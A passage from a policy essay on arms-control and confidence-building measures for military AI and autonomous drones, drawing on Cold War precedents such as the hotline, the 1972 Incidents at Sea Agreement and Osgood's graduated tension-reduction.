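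Xi also proposed a crisis-communication mechanism for the three powers, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. It could matter more than the declaration if the powers set it up. Earlier in 2026, the United States had given Russia and China detailed proposals on possible first steps and shared proposals among the five recognised nuclear powers, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*.

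Those five, which include Britain and France, are the natural group for a rule on nuclear command. They have made joint promises before. In the White House's *P5 Statement on Preventing Nuclear War and Avoiding Arms Races* (2022), dated 3 January, they called avoiding war between nuclear powers and reducing strategic risks their "foremost responsibilities". Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks later and soon hinted at nuclear use.

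Russia's absence from the American-Chinese talks does less harm in the case of an accident at sea, because the United States and Russia already have a hotline, an agreement on naval incidents and centres for exchanging notices about nuclear risks, all dating from the Cold War. The United States is still trying to get China to accept the equivalents.

### A line that someone must answer

During the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, one of Nikita Khrushchev's letters took nearly 12 hours to reach President Kennedy. In June 1963, the two governments agreed to set up a teleprinter hotline between their capitals. They chose text because a leader speaking through an interpreter in the middle of the night could easily say the wrong thing. Neither side had to reveal anything about its weapons to use the hotline, and each could decide what to send.

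The hotline worked in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. When Israeli forces attacked an American spy ship, the Liberty, Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were heading for the ship only to investigate. Soviet officers who saw the aircraft on radar might otherwise have thought the United States was joining the war. A fleet that loses control of an armed drone would need to send a similar message.

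A hotline cannot settle the quarrel behind a crisis. The United States used it again during the Middle East war of 1973, but Leonid Brezhnev still threatened to send troops to Egypt, and Washington still put its forces on a higher alert worldwide. In October 2016 Barack Obama used the risk-reduction channel to warn Putin about interference in the American election, but the leaks of stolen emails continued until election day.

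With China, the usual problem has been getting an answer. American diplomats spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials after the aircraft collision of 2001. In August 2022 Beijing suspended several military channels in protest at a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives. When an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The channels reopened after Biden and Xi met in November 2023.

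Chinese officials object to American patrols near their coast, and some have compared crisis channels to seat belts that encourage a driver to speed, since the United States may run more patrols if they become safer. Beijing also treats contact as something to grant or withdraw, so a channel that depends on senior officials tends to close just when both sides need it. A line between duty officers who exchange routine messages every day might last longer, since closing it would take a deliberate order and the officers would notice at once if it went quiet. Triolo thinks an incident channel could remain useful in tense periods, but that its survival depends on how well it protects sensitive information.

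### Rules for ships that meet

In May 1967 an American destroyer, the Walker, scraped against Soviet destroyers twice in two days in the Sea of Japan. The two navies had been shadowing each other for years, sometimes cutting across bows or aiming guns. In 1972 the two countries signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. It requires captains to keep clear of each other's formations, use agreed signals, and not simulate attacks by pointing guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. Naval officers from both countries meet every year to review incidents.

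Neither navy had to give up a ship or explain how its weapons worked. A captain could see for himself whether the other ship was keeping the rules, and each navy wanted its own sailors to come home. The annual meetings were private, so officers could admit mistakes that their governments would have denied in public. Dangerous encounters became less common, and the agreement outlasted the Soviet Union.

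The American-Soviet agreement on naval encounters failed where the two governments disagreed about who had a right to be there. In February 1988 two American warships sailed through waters off Crimea that the Soviet Union claimed, to show that foreign navies could pass, and Soviet warships deliberately rammed them. The United States and China had the same trouble after agreeing on similar rules in 2014. In 2018 a Chinese destroyer came within about 40 metres of the American destroyer Decatur near a disputed reef in the South China Sea. The Chinese captain knew the rules, but his government considered the Decatur an intruder.

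*AI and International Stability* (2021), a CNAS paper by Horowitz and Scharre, proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" on this model. The agreement might require uncrewed craft to turn away in a predictable direction, keep their weapons pointed away from a rival's vessels and hold fire on them until a person approves. It could also specify which office to call when a craft loses contact and who gets a disabled boat back. A rule on returning craft could have reduced the dispute in 2016, when China seized an American underwater drone.

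The 1972 agreement covers aircraft as well as ships, and it was still in force when a Russian fighter struck an American drone over the Black Sea in 2023. But it was written on the assumption that a commander would be on board. It asks commanders of aircraft to use "the greatest caution", and software can apply that instruction only as far as engineers have expressed it in numbers.

An incidents agreement would mostly reveal behaviour that a rival can watch anyway. The one real drawback is that if everybody knows an uncrewed boat will always give way, a few fishing vessels can force it out of any stretch of sea. An agreement could address this by having the boat stop and call its operator after a second close approach, but the rival would then know how to make it stop.

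Horowitz and Scharre also suggest marking autonomous craft so that other crews can recognize them. A captain who noticed a light or radio signal marking the craft as autonomous would know not to expect a human reply. He would also know that he could seize or sink the craft without killing anyone, so navies might want to switch the marking off in the places where it would be most useful.

The experts in the CNAS and Hoover game concluded that a distrustful navy still has reason to follow such rules. If its boats behave predictably, they are less likely to start a war it did not choose, and it can drop the rules as soon as a war begins.

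### A person in charge of nuclear weapons

A nuclear rule could begin with the 2024 sentence and add procedures for officers to follow. Governments could promise that no software will be able to send a launch order by itself and that two people will have to confirm any such order. Horowitz and Scharre would also ban uncrewed craft that carry nuclear weapons, since a state might lose control of one or a rival might capture it. Russia has built a nuclear-armed underwater drone and would probably refuse that ban.

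On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, thought an attack with so few missiles made no sense and reported it as a false alarm. He was right. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight on clouds as launches.

Suppose a warning system produces one false alarm every five years. A machine that launched missiles on every warning would start a nuclear war by mistake about once every five years. If a person checks each warning and rejects 99 of every 100 false ones, the average wait for a mistaken launch is 500 years. But if officers get used to trusting the machine and reject only half of the false warnings, the average wait falls to ten years. A rule that only requires a person to press the button would therefore lose most of its value if that person has two minutes and no other source of information.

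A government could make the basic promise without revealing secrets. It might describe its procedures in general terms, but it would not say where its command posts are or how its codes work. Rivals could check very little, but each leader has their own reasons to keep the promise.

A government that fears losing its leaders in a first strike would need more than a promise before it gave up automatic retaliation. Extra submarines or mobile command posts could make it unnecessary, though a rival might see them as part of a build-up.

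### Announcing a test

A thousand drones taking off at once look much the same in a test as in an attack. Rivals could agree to tell each other beforehand the dates, the area and the rough number of craft, and perhaps that some would fly without pilots. Since 1988 Washington and Moscow have had to give each other at least 24 hours' warning of long-range missile launches. China and Russia signed a similar agreement in 2009. In September 2024 China gave the United States some notice before firing a long-range missile into the Pacific, although no agreement required it to.

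A rival would learn nothing about the software from the notice, but it would learn where to send its spy ships. A government would probably announce tests that outsiders would see anyway and keep the sensitive ones small or run them in a simulator. Any threshold gives states a reason to stay below it. Under the Vienna Document, European states must invite observers to exercises with more than 13,000 troops, and Russia declared 12,700 for its Zapad exercise in 2017. Western governments thought the real number was several times higher. Russia stopped sharing information under the agreement in 2023.

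Notices also fail to reach the people who need them. In January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia weeks earlier, but nobody had passed the message to the radar crews, who saw something that resembled a missile launched from an American submarine. Officers brought President Yeltsin the briefcase he would use to order a nuclear strike, and it took several minutes to establish that the rocket was heading away from Russia.

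An attacker can use an announced exercise as cover, so a notice should also give an end date. Russia had said its troops would leave Belarus when an exercise finished on 20 February 2022. That day Belarus announced they were staying, and four days later they invaded Ukraine. War on the Rocks argues that confidence-building measures are unlikely to deter an aggressor, but that a departure from expected behaviour can serve as an early warning. That gives a government reason to keep exchanging notices even with a rival it distrusts.

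### Keeping a distance

Buffer distances give people time to find out what is happening. If a captain needs ten minutes to identify a craft and call its owner, a boat doing 50 kilometres an hour should stay more than eight kilometres away, and a drone flying at 200 kilometres an hour should stay more than 33 kilometres away. A single distance for both would therefore be either too short for aircraft or much longer than boats need.

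In September 2018 North and South Korea agreed to keep drones out of zones extending 10 to 15 kilometres from the line that divides the two countries. In December 2022 five North Korean drones crossed the line, and one reached the northern part of Seoul. South Korea sent its own drones north in reply. It suspended part of the agreement in November 2023, after North Korea launched a spy satellite, and the North then abandoned the rest. South Korean critics had complained from the start that the zones made it harder to watch North Korean artillery near the border.

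A coastal buffer would be difficult around Taiwan. A 50-kilometre buffer on each side of the strait would leave only 30 kilometres between them at the narrowest point. It would also keep Taiwan's armed sea drones away from the waters where an invasion fleet would assemble. Beijing would have to accept that Taiwan has its own coast to protect. In the South China Sea, governments would first have to decide whether an artificial island gets a buffer.

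Minimum distances between ships would avoid most of these problems. Rivals could agree to keep armed uncrewed craft a set number of minutes' travel from any crewed warship, wherever it is. The Soviet navy wanted fixed distances in the 1972 agreement, but the Americans resisted, partly to keep their freedom to manoeuvre. The case for fixed distances is stronger for uncrewed craft, which have nobody on board to judge what looks threatening.

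Radar could show whether larger craft were staying beyond the agreed distance, though it would miss many small ones. A navy would reveal only what its rival could already detect. The limit could become a danger if captains had standing orders to shoot at whatever crossed it, so the first response to a crossing should be a call.

### Weapons that switch themselves off

States agreed in a 1907 Hague convention that some weapons must deactivate themselves. A floating contact mine must become harmless within an hour of its owner losing control of it, and a torpedo must become harmless if it misses. The CCW's later amended protocol on mines, which the United States, China and Russia have all joined, sets numerical limits for antipersonnel mines scattered from aircraft or artillery. At least 90 percent must destroy themselves within 30 days, and a backup must leave no more than one in a thousand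 working after 120 days.

An armed drone could follow similar rules. If it lost contact in peacetime, it would disarm its warhead, try to return to base, and shut down after a set time. A drone boat that travels at 50 kilometres an hour and disarms after 30 minutes cannot attack anything more than 25 kilometres away, so a timer and a buffer distance give more protection together than either does alone.

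Recall is riskier than a timer because it depends on a message. An enemy who stole the code could send a whole fleet home, and an enemy who jammed the signal could stop the owner from recalling it. A timer needs no message, but a rival who knew its exact setting could jam the drone for that long and then collect it, so governments should declare only an upper limit.

No army will accept a timer that disarms its drones whenever the enemy jams them in a war. A rule requiring such timers would have to apply only in peacetime, and a rival could not see whether the timers were on. A distrustful state would comply because its own runaway weapons could embarrass and endanger it. It has little reason to want an armed boat drifting past a foreign port after the operators have lost control of it.

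### Sharing the exam without the answers

Two governments could agree on how to test an autonomous weapon without showing each other the weapon. A shared standard might list the test conditions, such as jamming, false satellite signals, a lost communications link or a fishing boat on a crossing course, and set the number of trials a weapon must pass. Each government would run the tests in its own country.

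To show with 95 percent confidence that a weapon fires wrongly in fewer than one in 100,000 encounters, testers need nearly 300,000 trials without a mistake. At 100 trials a day, that would take more than eight years. Testers would therefore have to run most of the trials in simulators, and a useful standard would have to define what makes a simulator realistic.

Sharing test methods reveals less than sharing results, since a list of failures would show an enemy where to attack. But better tests also improve the rival's weapons. Governments have sometimes accepted this. In 1962 a Pentagon official spoke publicly about the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of American nuclear weapons, partly in the hope that Soviet engineers would copy the idea. A Soviet bomb that a rogue officer could not set off made Americans safer too. The benefit is less clear for a drone that recognises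 ships more reliably, because the improvement that helps it avoid a ferry also helps it find a destroyer. Rivals would therefore do better to start with tests for lost communication links and unintended firing.

### Going first

A government can start reducing tension before there is an agreement. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a plan he called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction. One side announces a small concession, explains that it wants to reduce tension, and invites the other to respond with a step of its own choosing. It then makes the concession on schedule, whether or not the other side has replied. If the rival responds, the next step is larger. If the rival takes advantage, the first side resists firmly and goes back to small steps. It keeps its ability to defend itself and to retaliate throughout.

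Osgood wanted steps that the other side could see and check. The United States might announce, for example, that its armed uncrewed boats will stay 100 kilometres from China's mainland coast for six months. China could respond by giving notice of its swarm tests.

Events in 1963 resembled Osgood's plan, although how far he influenced them is uncertain. On 10 June Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full. The hotline agreement followed on 20 June, and in August the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned all nuclear tests except those underground.

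A larger exchange took place in 1991. On 27 September George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would scrap its nuclear artillery shells and short-range ground-launched nuclear missiles, and take tactical nuclear weapons off its ships. Mikhail Gorbachev answered with similar cuts eight days later. Thousands of weapons left service without a treaty or inspections. The conditions were unusually good, because the Warsaw Pact had just dissolved and neither army had much use left for nuclear shells. American officials later complained that Russia had not kept all of its promises, but without inspections they could not prove it.

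Limiting one's own weapons before a rival does has lost favour in Washington. CGSR (2026), a research centre at the American nuclear weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, included "Rejecting Unilateral Restraint" in one session's title at a conference on the next era of arms control.

Patell and Guest (2026) argue in *Demonstrating Restraint* that restraint is still worth considering, though their subject is very powerful AI, not drones. Rivals might fear that such AI would let the United States threaten their survival, and might attack before it was developed. Restraint here means a credible American commitment not to use AI to threaten them in this way. One way for the United States to make that commitment credible is to bind itself, for instance with a public vow that would be damaging to break.

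A rival may learn little from the United States' present behaviour about how it would act once it had become far more powerful. Governments also change. Whatever Xi concluded about Biden's intentions in November 2024, he was dealing with a different president two months later.

Suppose a government would lose 5 points of reputation by breaking a promise. If breaking it would bring world dominance, worth 50 points, an aggressive government would make the promise and wait for a chance to break it. But if the government would gain only 2 points by sending armed drone boats too close to a rival's coast, the same loss of reputation could be enough to deter it. Limits on drones therefore have an advantage over promises about future superintelligence, though this advantage disappears on the eve of an invasion, when those boats might be worth a great deal.

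Patell and Guest also point out that reassurance does not have to be complete. If a rival would strike first only when it saw more than a 30 percent chance of being crushed later, lowering its estimate from 35 to 25 percent can prevent a war. Kydd's costly signals, by contrast, require a step that an untrustworthy state would refuse to take.

### Cover for a build-up?

Critics object that such measures let governments look peaceful while they arm. They can point to the 1963 test ban, after which both superpowers went on testing underground and the Soviet Union increased its long-range missiles from around 200 in the mid-1960s to more than 1,000 by the end of the decade. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, Washington tightened its restrictions on advanced chips for China, and Bessent said that the understanding on human involvement had "nothing to do with competition". Neither government has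 announced that it will build fewer weapons.

Each side also worries that the talks themselves will help the other. Senate Foreign Relations Democrats welcomed plans for American-Chinese discussions on AI safety, but warned that the talks must not become a "Trojan Horse for technological surrender", referring to the sale of advanced chips to China. Beijing's complaint about seat belts reflects its own fear that safety rules will help American forces stay near its coast.

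Defenders can answer that both countries were going to arm anyway. Cutting the hotline would not have reduced the Soviet missile build-up. A state that keeps its forces and its intelligence services loses little if its rival turns out to be insincere. In response to a similar charge, Patell and Guest argue that the purpose of restraint is to protect the United States from a war, whatever it does for anyone else. They note that during the Cold War, Washington sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability when it could have tried to improve its chances of winning.

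That answer works for measures that change what officers do. After 1972, for example, an American captain who trained his guns on a Soviet ship was disobeying his own navy. The answer works less well for statements that governments can present in place of a limit, as American diplomats did in Geneva with the Trump-Xi discussion. Nobody has yet named an order that an American or Chinese officer must follow because of what Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen. War on the Rocks warns that negotiating confidence-building measures can become an end in itself.
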